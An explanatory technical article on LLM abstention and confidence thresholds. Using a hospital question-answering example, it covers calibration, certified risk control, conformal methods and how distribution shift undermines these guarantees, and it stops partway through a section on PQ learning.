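# Do Abstention and Confidence Thresholds Hold on Novel, High-Stakes Queries After Deployment?

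## How a system decides when not to answer

Selective prediction lets an automatic system decline some of the questions it receives. The system gives each answer a confidence score, which is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right, and an operator sets a threshold. The system answers if the score meets or exceeds the threshold. Otherwise it abstains, for example by replying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person or another system. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule of this kind in papers published in 1957 and 1970, and some papers still call the approach classification with rejection.

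The operator usually sets the threshold using past questions with known answers (the calibration set), choosing a confidence cut-off above which errors were rare enough. Whether errors stay rare after deployment depends on how closely the new questions resemble the old ones.

A hospital might run a medical question-answering model that ward staff use to ask about doses, drug interactions and likely diagnoses. If the confidence score is 0.8 or more, the model's answer appears on the screen; otherwise the question goes to a clinician on call.

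Without a threshold, models differ widely in when they choose not to answer. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra the same 200 synthetic patient descriptions, most of them incomplete. Each model could diagnose, ask for one more piece of evidence, or defer to a clinician. At least two of the models chose differently in 137 cases. They still disagreed in 37 of the 50 cases that showed the full record, often because Qwen asked for more evidence when there was none left to give. A numerical threshold at least lets an operator see and adjust the point at which a system declines to answer.

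### Where the score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each, so the score that takes the least computation is the average or product of those probabilities over the answer. But these probabilities apply to a particular wording. "Stop the warfarin" and "discontinue warfarin" are the same advice, but the model splits its probability between them. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) makes the same point about medical models, that the probability of a string is not the probability of the decision it expresses. Later training can also make the probabilities less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities closely matched the model's accuracy after its first stage of training but matched it less closely after reinforcement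 learning.

A system can also ask the model how confident it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prompts a model with its own earlier answer and ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Tang and Chen read the literature as showing that a medical model's confidence carries little information about whether its answer is right, both when the model states the figure and when researchers compute it from token probabilities.

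A third source is agreement among repeated samples. If a model answers the same dosing question five times, giving 500 mg four times and 250 mg once, the majority answer's share, 0.8, can serve as the score. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the samples by meaning, so that differences in wording do not count as disagreement, and measuring how evenly the samples spread across the groups. Both methods require generating several answers per question.

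Finally, a second model can learn to predict the first one's errors. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a small classifier on seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the answering model's five highest probabilities. More recent predictors, known as probes, use the answering model's internal activations. Both kinds must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

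How well a system withholds wrong answers depends a good deal on which confidence score it uses. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on three small open models and three sets of factual questions, keeping the number of answered questions equal. Of the answers withheld using average token probability, 59% were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy.

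### Coverage and selective risk

A threshold affects both coverage, the share of queries that the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Suppose the hospital's model receives ten queries, listed here from highest to lowest score. The last two columns give coverage and selective risk when the threshold equals that row's score.

| Confidence score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
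|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.86 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

With the threshold at 0.8, the model answers six queries and gets one wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 1/6. Plotting the last column against the third gives the risk–coverage curve. Risk tends to rise with coverage, but not at every step. For example, a hospital with a target risk (written α) of 15% would miss it at a threshold of 0.8 and meet it at 0.7. Ten queries are far too few for choosing a threshold.

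The area under the curve summarizes performance over all thresholds. Here it is 0.13, the average of the last column. Scores in random order would give 0.30 on average, which is the model's overall error rate. A perfect order, with all seven right answers ranked first, would give 0.06.

Coverage or selective risk can mislead when reported alone. Zhang and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. One answers just 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right; the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks ten times safer by selective risk. But the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only its most confident 5%, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed. Error rates also depend on the denominator. Yang and Wu report a "wrong decision rate" over all cases, including those the model declined, which equals coverage times selective risk. In the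 table, a threshold of 0.7 gives one error in ten queries but one error in seven answers, and the second rate is the one that applies to someone reading an answer.

### Where to put the threshold

Chow's rule settles the threshold by comparing costs. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1, and an abstention cost c. If the best available answer has probability q of being right, then answering has an expected cost of 1 − q and abstaining costs c. Answering is the better choice, or at least no worse, when 1 − q ≤ c, which is to say when

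q ≥ 1 − c.

If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, c is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the decision depends only on whether q is above the threshold, so it is the same whether q is 0.88 or 0.96. Like most researchers in the field, they assume that c is below 0.5, so the system never answers when q is below 0.5.

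The confidence threshold is 1 − c/E, where c is the harm from abstaining and E is the harm from a wrong answer, so it depends only on their ratio. A wrong answer about a mild painkiller might do five times the harm of a needless referral, which gives a threshold of 0.8. For a blood thinner the factor might be a hundred, which raises the threshold to 0.99. A single threshold for the whole hospital is therefore too strict for some queries and too lax for others.

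Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. If q is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a positive expected score when q − L(1 − q) is above zero, so the threshold for q is L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The researchers put such scoring rules into the prompt, left the model to decide whether to answer, and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

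Training can make a model more responsive to a stated accuracy target without making it meet that target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to follow an accuracy target written in the prompt. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the model's average abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its average accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%, which was still below the 90% target.

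### Calibration and ranking quality

Chow's rule uses q, the true probability that an answer is right, but the system has only a score. Two different properties determine how well that score can substitute for q.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. In the standard example, from the statistician A. P. Dawid, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Ranking quality is how well a confidence score puts right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the score's numerical values.

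A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated but rank its answers poorly, or the reverse. Suppose two models each answer ten queries and get seven right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. That is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so with a threshold of 0.8 the model abstains on every query, and with a threshold of 0.6 it lets all three errors through. Model B gives its seven right answers 0.99 and its three wrong ones 0.95. These scores rank every right answer above every wrong one, but they are poorly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.8, Model B answers every query and is wrong 30% of the time, although a threshold of 0.97 would have removed every error.

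A threshold set in advance by weighing the harm of wrong answers against the harm of abstaining needs calibrated scores. If answers with score s are right a fraction s of the time, then answers scoring at least t are right, on average, at least a fraction t of the time. He and colleagues make this argument for a score equal to the true probability, and stress that it describes an ideal and guarantees nothing about a trained model. How well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones then determines how many queries the system can answer at that level of risk.

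A threshold tuned on past queries depends less on the confidence scores being accurate. Based on Model B's record, the threshold would be set at 0.97 and would work well, but only as long as 0.97 keeps separating right answers from wrong ones as it did in the calibration set. The same condition applies to certified thresholds, which come with a proof that selective risk stays below α under stated assumptions.

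Good calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that recalibration cannot repair a bad ranking if it keeps the scores in the same order. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), a model was trained to choose between solving a mathematics problem and delegating it. It chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but 21% of its individual choices were wrong.

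Calibration and ranking are linked in one situation that matters after deployment. If confidence scores are accurate on familiar queries but inflated on unfamiliar ones, then in a mixed stream, wrong answers to unfamiliar queries score higher than right answers to familiar ones. Kamath and colleagues conclude that uneven miscalibration is also a ranking failure.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary of calibration. One sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

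ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|.

The six queries in the table that score above 0.8 have an average score of 0.905 and an accuracy of 0.833, while the other four have an average score of 0.608 and an accuracy of 0.5. Weighting each group's gap between score and accuracy by its share of the queries gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.072 + 0.4 × 0.108, or about 0.09. Model A has an ECE of zero, which shows how little ECE reflects ranking. ECE can also hide poor calibration above a strict threshold. If only 2% of answers score above 0.99 and their accuracy is 30 points below their average score, they add just 0.006 to the ECE.

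The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For an answer with true probability q and stated probability p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because overstating or understating confidence always worsens the expected score, which makes it suitable for training a model's probabilities. *SanSi* (2026) contrasts it with a plain reward for correct answers, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option and so doesn't train the model to express uncertainty.

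The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together, so it can mislead anyone who cares about only one of them. The ten queries in the table have a Brier score of 0.17, and Model A has a score of 0.21. Model B has the worst score, 0.27, even though it would make no errors with a well-placed threshold.

### How new queries differ from old ones

Deployment shift is any difference between the calibration set and the queries a system receives in use. Statisticians distinguish three forms, which occur together in practice.

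Under covariate shift, the mix of queries changes but the right answer to each query stays the same. For example, when a hospital opens a children's ward, questions about infant doses go from rare to routine. The right dose for a given infant has not changed, but the threshold was set using records almost entirely about adults.

In label shift, the frequencies of the right answers change, but the queries belonging to each answer look the same. Suppose a set of symptoms appears in 60% of patients with influenza and 20% of patients without it. When one patient in ten has influenza, the probability that a patient with those symptoms has it is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. In an epidemic, when four in ten have it, that probability rises to 67%. A model that still answers "not influenza" for these patients with a confidence of 0.75 is now right only a third of the time.

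In concept shift, the correct answer to a query changes but the query does not. For example, after a regulator withdraws a drug, recommending it becomes an error. Because the query is worded the same way, a model without access to the news still recommends the drug, with the same confidence score as before.

Rabanser notes that unreliable confidence may lead a system to abstain too often or to answer queries it should have declined. Distribution shift can cause either error. Unnecessary abstentions waste clinicians' time and show up quickly in their workload, but answers the system should have withheld can go unnoticed until somebody checks them.

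A query is novel if its kind is rare in, or absent from, the calibration set used to choose the threshold. Even a textbook question is novel if nobody at the hospital had asked anything like it before. A query is high-stakes when an error would do far more harm than an abstention. Abstaining may also do harm, as when the system refers a question at three in the morning and no clinician is free. Chow's rule then lowers the threshold.

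A question about an overdose of a newly approved drug in a newborn is both novel and high-stakes, and each property makes the other harder to handle. When the stakes are high, the error rate must be very low, and confirming a low error rate takes many checked answers. For example, if the acceptable error rate is 1%, a model that errs on 2% of such queries still has a 13% chance of answering a hundred of them without a mistake. A hospital does not have a hundred checked answers for a novel kind of query, and it may have none.

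## What a certified threshold promises, and how shift breaks it

An operator with a few hundred checked answers can certify a threshold by fixed-sequence testing, a method from multiple testing that *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applied to abstention. Before testing, the operator sets the target risk, α, and the acceptable chance of certifying a threshold that is too lax, δ.

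### Certifying a threshold step by step

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 past queries with checked answers and sets α at 5% and δ at 10%. It lists five candidate thresholds from strict to permissive, before looking at which answers were wrong. At each threshold it counts the answers and the errors, then computes an upper confidence bound on selective risk. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still have a 10% chance of occurring. For k errors among n answers, it is the value u that solves

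P(Binomial(n, u) ≤ k) = δ.

A threshold passes if its bound is no higher than α. The hospital tests the thresholds in the order listed, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed risk | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.3% | pass |
| 0.90 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 3.8% | pass |
| 0.85 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.5% | pass, keep |
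| 0.80 | 700 | 28 | 4.0% | 5.1% | fail, stop |
| 0.75 | 800 | 30 | 3.8% | 4.8% | never reached |

At a threshold of 0.80, the observed risk is below the target, but 28 errors in 700 answers could easily come from a true rate slightly above 5%. So the hospital keeps 0.85 and answers 60% of queries. There is at most a 10% chance of drawing a calibration set that leads the procedure to choose a threshold with a true selective risk above 5%.

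The hospital has to stop at 0.80, even though 0.75 would have passed, because the stopping rule lets it use the full 10% at every step. The first threshold on the list whose true risk exceeds 5% has at most a 10% chance of passing. The procedure can't certify that threshold or any later one unless that threshold passes, so the chance of certifying any threshold whose true risk exceeds 5% is also at most 10%. This argument fails if the hospital chooses the order after seeing the calibration outcomes, because it could then start with thresholds that passed by luck.

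A list of thresholds can also start too strictly. With 20 answers and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still 11%, so if the model answered only 20 queries at the first threshold, that threshold would fail and the hospital would certify nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold at which the model answered fewer than 25 calibration images in their test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

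The alternative is to test every threshold and divide δ among them. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) does this for language models and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes. With five thresholds, each gets 2%, which raises the bound at 0.85 from 4.5% to 5.2%. The hospital would then have to use 0.90 and answer 400 queries instead of 600. If it tested all five at the full 10% and kept 0.75, no proof would support that choice. The paper's pseudocode does something similar, using the undivided δ at every observed score, although its theorem requires the divided one.

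Picking the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable is risky even without distribution shift. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact case in which this rule, applied to the raw error count, exceeds its target on well-behaved data. At a 5% target, each extra right answer adds 0.05 of slack and each wrong one uses up 0.95, so a lucky run of right answers can make a lax threshold look safe.

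None of this guarantees that the system will answer much. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, point out that a certificate on risk alone can be vacuously safe, because the system may abstain on nearly everything. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum price. If a model would be wrong on a share μ of all queries and μ exceeds α, it must abstain on at least

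(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, however good its confidence score. A model that is wrong 30% of the time must abstain on at least 26% of queries to reach a 5% target. If harder queries push its overall error to 50%, the minimum rises to 47%. A system that still abstains on only 40%, as the hospital's does at 0.85, is then over its target no matter how well it ranks its answers.

### Conformal sets control a different error rate

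Much of the literature on guarantees for machine learning concerns conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), a textbook, describes the basic method. A scoring function measures how badly an answer fits the model's prediction, and the operator scores the right answer to each calibration query. With 1,000 calibration queries and α at 10%, the operator takes the 901st lowest score as the cut-off. For a new query, the set contains every candidate that scores no higher than the cut-off. If old and new queries are exchangeable, the score of the new right answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

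That 90% is a share of all queries, not of the answered ones. Suppose a system answers when the set holds one candidate and abstains when it holds several. Out of 1,000 queries, about 100 sets may miss the right answer, and most of those misses could be in sets with one candidate. If 300 sets have one candidate and 90 of those miss the right answer, the selective risk is 30%. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested conformal sets as an abstention rule on two small language models and recorded selective risks of 24.5% and 12.1%. The paper attributes these risks to the sets controlling the wrong quantity, but the inputs had also shifted, which may explain part of the error.

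Conformal risk control, a related method, can limit wrong answers as a share of all queries, but not as a share of the answers given. Chen and Li (2026) used it in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* to set a target of wrong answers on 6.5% of all problems for a model solving mathematics problems. On one benchmark, the model answered 41.0% of the problems and was wrong on 7.1% of all problems, close to the target. However, its selective risk, the share of its submitted answers that were wrong, was 7.1 out of 41.0, or 17%.

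The two promises also differ in how they account for variation between calibration sets. Conformal coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 1,000 calibration queries, the coverage from a particular set varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Fixed-sequence testing instead limits to δ the chance of drawing a misleading calibration set.

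### Where the proof needs new queries to resemble old ones

Dong and Shinnou explain the step the certificate depends on. At a given threshold, each calibration query is withheld, answered correctly or answered incorrectly. If the queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the number of wrong answers among n answered queries follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the selective risk. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the observed number of wrong answers to bound that risk.

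The assumption means that the 600 calibration answers above 0.85 share one underlying error rate, and it lets the hospital treat that rate as the error rate for next month's queries. The second use is the fragile one, because the 4.5% bound is calculated without any new queries and would be the same whatever queries arrived next.

The binomial step needs a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook that exchangeability is enough for conformal coverage averaged over calibration sets, but that a guarantee holding with high probability over the calibration draw needs independent draws from one distribution. Dong and Shinnou treat the two assumptions as equivalent, and their proof uses the stronger one. Both assumptions require next month's queries to come from the same source as last year's, and for a deployed system this shared requirement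 matters more than the difference between them.

When they don't, total variation distance limits the damage. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. "The answer is wrong" is an event. So if d is the distance between the old and new answered queries, each taken together with its right answer, then

new selective risk ≤ old selective risk + d.

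If the operator measures the distance over all incoming queries, answered or not, selective risk can rise by as much as that distance divided by the coverage before the shift. This is because the shift can turn right answers into wrong ones, and selective risk is the error rate among answered queries only. At 60% coverage, a distance of 0.06 allows selective risk to rise by ten percentage points.

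Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound for prediction sets, in which every calibration query may come from its own distribution and the operator may give some records more weight than others:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the weight on calibration query i, and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes if query i and the new query swap places. For independent queries, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the two queries' distributions. If that distance is 0.05 for every calibration query and all have equal weight, coverage can fall by almost ten points, so a 90% guarantee becomes a guarantee of about 80%. Putting less weight on older calibration queries tightens the bound if the oldest are the least like the new query.

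Nobody knows the distance, however. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without the two probability densities, which no hospital has for free-text questions. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that compares only the models' prediction errors. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller. But both versions use scores that compare a prediction with the right answer, so the hospital would have to check the answers to new queries before it could compute those scores.

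### When the mix of topics changes

A covariate shift can break a certificate without making any query harder. Suppose that the hospital's answered queries are wrong 2% of the time on familiar topics and 25% of the time on unfamiliar ones. In the calibration period, 95% of the answered queries concern familiar topics, so selective risk is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 25% = 3.15%.

With enough records, this passes comfortably at a 5% target. Then the hospital opens new wards, and the answered mix becomes 60% familiar and 40% unfamiliar:

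0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 25% = 11.2%.

The model is as good at each kind of question as before, and every answer still scores above the threshold. But it misses the target once unfamiliar topics make up more than 13% of the answered queries.

The total variation distance between the two mixes of answered queries is at least 0.35, the share that moved from familiar to unfamiliar topics. If only the topic mix changed, the distance is exactly 0.35, so the bound allows risk to rise by up to 35 percentage points. Risk rises by 8 points here, which is 0.35 times the gap between the two error rates. It would rise by the full 35 only if the model were always right on familiar topics and always wrong on unfamiliar ones.

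The certificate can fail even if the confidence score drops on unfamiliar topics, as a sensible score should. Suppose the system answers 80% of familiar queries and only 40% of unfamiliar ones. The change in the answered mix then corresponds to unfamiliar topics growing from about 10% to 57% of incoming queries. Coverage falls from 76% to 57%, so the system looks more cautious to staff, but its answers are wrong three and a half times as often.

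### When the condition becomes rarer

Label shift can break a certificate in the same way that it made the model's stated confidence wrong in the influenza example. Suppose a model reads scans for a condition that 20% of patients have. It flags 72% of patients who have the condition and 2% of those who don't, so a flag is 36 times as likely for a patient with the condition as for one without it (the likelihood ratio). Out of 10,000 patients, the model flags 1,440 of the 2,000 who have the condition and 160 of the 8,000 who don't. It gives each flag 90% confidence, which is correct because 1,440 of the 1,600 flagged patients have the condition.

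The hospital then begins to scan everyone who comes in, and only 2% of these patients have the condition. The odds of having it before the scan are now 2 to 98. Multiplying by 36 gives 72 to 98, or a probability of about 42%. Out of 10,000 patients, the model flags 144 of the 200 with the condition and 196 of the 9,800 without it. It still reports 90% confidence. The hospital certified positive findings at a risk of 10%, but the risk is now 58%.

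A certificate covering all the model's findings, positive and negative, would not reveal this. In 10,000 patients, the model makes 720 errors at 20% prevalence, most of them missed cases, and 252 at 2%. Its overall error rate falls from 7.2% to 2.5%, even though most of its positive findings are wrong at the lower prevalence.

### When the right answers change

Both failures can be corrected in theory. If the hospital knew the new mix of topics or the new prevalence, it could reweight its old records to match. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that reweighting restores conformal coverage after any shift, provided that the operator knows the ratio of new to old probability for each pair of query and right answer, and that no pair has gone from impossible to possible. Under covariate shift, this ratio depends only on the query, and the system sees the new queries. Under label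 shift, it depends only on how much more or less common each right answer has become.

Under concept shift, the ratio depends on which answer goes with each query, and the hospital does not know this. For example, in every old record where the model recommended the withdrawn drug, the recommendation is marked correct. Reweighting changes how much each record counts, but it cannot turn any of those recommendations into errors.

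Neither more old data nor a better confidence score computed from the same inputs would help. Suppose two hospitals have identical records and new queries, but only the first is in a country that has withdrawn the drug. A model without access to that news gives both hospitals the same answers and scores. Any rule that allows the recommendation gives the first hospital a wrong answer, and any rule that blocks it withholds a right answer from the second. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) notes the same limitation in weighted conformal prediction, which cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Distinguishing the two hospitals requires a checked answer or outside information about the change.

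### The promise is an average

Even if nothing shifts, a certificate for 5% selective risk limits the error rate only over the answered queries as a whole. Suppose questions about newborns make up 2% of those queries and the model gets every one wrong. If it errs on 3% of the rest, its selective risk is 4.9%, and the certificate holds. In general, if the certified risk is α, a group that makes up a share g of the answered queries can have an error rate as high as α/g, so the model can be wrong on every query in a group whose share is smaller than α.

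*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example for prediction intervals. A doctor's forecasts could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. Lawal and colleagues found a milder gap when they tested twelve methods on seven engineering datasets. Under a moderate shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 points below the average.

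Without assumptions about the data, the guarantee cannot usefully be extended to every individual query, as Vladimir Vovk and, separately, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved before Barber and colleagues took up the problem. The reason is easiest to see for a query whose exact details have never occurred before. A world that fits the hospital's records could be altered so that this query has a different right answer and appears extremely rarely, and a calibration set would almost certainly look the same in both worlds. A method that guarantees 95% coverage for every query in every possible world must therefore include the altered answer and, by the same reasoning, every other possible answer, so its prediction intervals are infinitely wide on average. For the same reason, a model that must either answer or abstain can only abstain.

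Barber and colleagues then ask for less: 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however one draws the group. There is a crude way to achieve this. If a method misses only 0.5% of cases overall, it cannot miss more than 5% of any tenth. Their main theorem shows that essentially nothing does better. Write g for the smallest group share and L(v) for the smallest average width that would cover a share v of cases if one knew the distribution. If the inputs vary continuously, so that no exact case ever recurs, any method that keeps the promise has an average width of at least

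the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαg).

At c = 1 this is the crude method, with 99.5% coverage everywhere. At c = 0 the method returns every possible value 95% of the time and nothing otherwise, which satisfies the guarantee but provides no useful information.

The crude method also needs many checked answers to certify a threshold. Certifying 5% selective risk with 90% confidence takes at least 45 checked answers, all of them correct. Extending that 5% limit to every group that makes up a tenth of the answers means certifying 0.5% overall, which takes 460 answers with no errors. For groups that make up a hundredth, the hospital would need about 4,600, again with no errors.

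These results rule out guarantees that hold for every possible distribution. A method can still do well for individual patients if outcomes vary smoothly with factors such as age and dose, but its guarantee then depends on that smoothness, which the hospital would have to assume. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) reviews later attempts to guarantee more than a plain average, and further impossibility results like these.

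The hospital can still name the groups in advance and certify each one separately. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves that this works for conformal sets, because if all the queries are exchangeable, so are the queries within any fixed group, and the ordinary guarantee applies there. The hospital could run the fixed-sequence procedure separately for adult doses, children's doses and drug interactions, and get a threshold for each. The groups may overlap. For that case, Barber and colleagues give a method that uses the widest interval required by any group the patient belongs to, and it works well as long as the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data.

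Group-by-group certification also protects against shifts in the mix of groups. If every group meets the target separately, any mixture of them does too, provided that nothing changes inside a group. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar topics, the unfamiliar queries had a 25% error rate and would have failed a 5% target. If no stricter threshold passed, the system would have abstained on all of them. After the new wards opened, selective risk would then have stayed at 2%, while coverage would have fallen from 72% to 34%.

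But each group needs its own checked answers. If a group has only twelve, all correct, the upper bound on its error rate is 17%, so the hospital cannot certify it at 5%. If the hospital has twenty groups and wants all twenty guarantees to hold at once with 90% confidence, each group needs at least 104 checked answers, all correct. A group with no records gets no threshold, so the system must abstain on it.

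The remaining case is a question about an overdose of a newly approved drug in a newborn. The system will never answer such questions if the hospital puts them in a separate group. Grouping them with newborn doses instead means applying a threshold calibrated on other drugs.

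## What can be guaranteed without answers to the new queries

A hospital can collect thousands of new queries before anyone has checked any of the answers. The queries alone show how the mix of queries is changing, which is enough to correct a threshold after some shifts or to identify queries for which the old records are no guide. Each method makes up for the missing answers by assuming something about how new queries relate to old ones.

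### Reweighting the old records

Importance weighting makes an old record count for more if its kind of query has become more common. The weight of a query x is

w(x) = probability of x among new queries ÷ probability of x among old queries.

In the earlier example, unfamiliar topics grew from 5% to 40% of the answered queries. Each unfamiliar record therefore gets a weight of 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8, and each familiar one gets 0.60 ÷ 0.95 = 0.63. The estimated selective risk is the total weight of the wrong answers divided by the total weight of all answers, which is 11.2%, compared with 3.15% for the unweighted records. The hospital would therefore learn, without checking any new answers, that its threshold fails.

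Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, build prediction sets this way. For a new query x, old record i gets the share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

and the new query gets the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum. The cut-off is the score below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies. Nobody knows how badly the right answer to the new query will score, so the method treats that score as infinite. The set then contains the right answer at least 1 − α of the time, provided that the relation between queries and right answers has not changed and that every query possible now was also possible before.

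One test of the method used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with the test data resampled to shift two of the five inputs. Ordinary 90% intervals covered only 82.2% of the shifted data. Intervals using the true weights covered 90.8%, although their coverage varied more from trial to trial.

Coverage varies more because a few heavy records dominate the calculation. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of records is

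(Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

If the hospital has 600 answered records, 30 of them on unfamiliar topics, the effective sample size is only 168. Each extra error among those 30 raises the estimated risk by 1.3 percentage points.

Guarantees based on the largest weight can be far more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small region has a weight of about 21 and everything else has a weight of about 0.99. Any bound scaled by the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller, although the distribution of queries has hardly changed.

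The weights also become extreme where calibration data are scarce. If a kind of query goes from one in 10,000 to one in 50, its weight is 200, and a calibration set of 1,000 records probably contains no example of it. With 1,000 records whose weights average 1 and α at 10%, a new query with a weight above 111 accounts for more than a tenth of the total weight. The cut-off then becomes infinite, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. A question about a drug that did not exist during calibration has no usable weight, because the formula divides by zero.

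The hospital would have to estimate the weights in any case, usually by training a classifier to tell old queries from new ones. With equal numbers of each, a query that the classifier rates 90% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. At 99% the weight is 99, and at 99.9% it is 999, so an error of less than one percentage point can change the weight tenfold. However, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that estimated weights can give less variable results than the true ones in large samples, if the estimate also uses the calibration queries.

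That helps only if the weights can be estimated well, which is doubtful for free text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, call estimating them from raw prompts infeasible, so they first convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. Even then, a large shift can give the new prompt so much weight that the set contains every answer. To prevent this, they replace the new prompt's weight with one computed from the calibration set, by default the largest weight there. This makes the sets more informative, but an unprecedented question now gets the same cut-off as an ordinary one and loses the protection that its large weight provided.

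### Abstaining where the old records leave the answer open

PQ learning avoids weights altogether. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, named it after the old distribution, P, and the new one, Q. The learner receives old examples with right answers and new examples without them, then decides which examples to reject. With high probability, it must meet two limits:

- wrong answers make up at most a share ε of all new examples;
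- rejections make up at most a share ε of examples from the old distribution.

The second limit applies to old examples because no method can guarantee answers to most of the new ones. If the new examples are nothing like the old, rejecting nearly all of them may be correct. But the limit does imply that the fraction of new examples the learner rejects is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. If that distance is 0.35, the learner rejects at most 35% plus ε.

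The guarantee assumes that a single rule from a known class gives the right answer to both old and new examples. In the main version, the answers are yes or no, and the answers to the old examples are all correct.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first fits a rule to the old examples. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with the first on every old example but disagrees on many new ones. It rejects the new examples on which the two rules disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule remains. Suppose all the hospital's old records concern adults, and doses below 500 mg were always safe. "Safe below 500 mg" fits these records, and so does "safe below 500 mg, except for infants". If the class contains both rules and many new queries concern infant doses below 500 mg, Rejectron rejects those queries.

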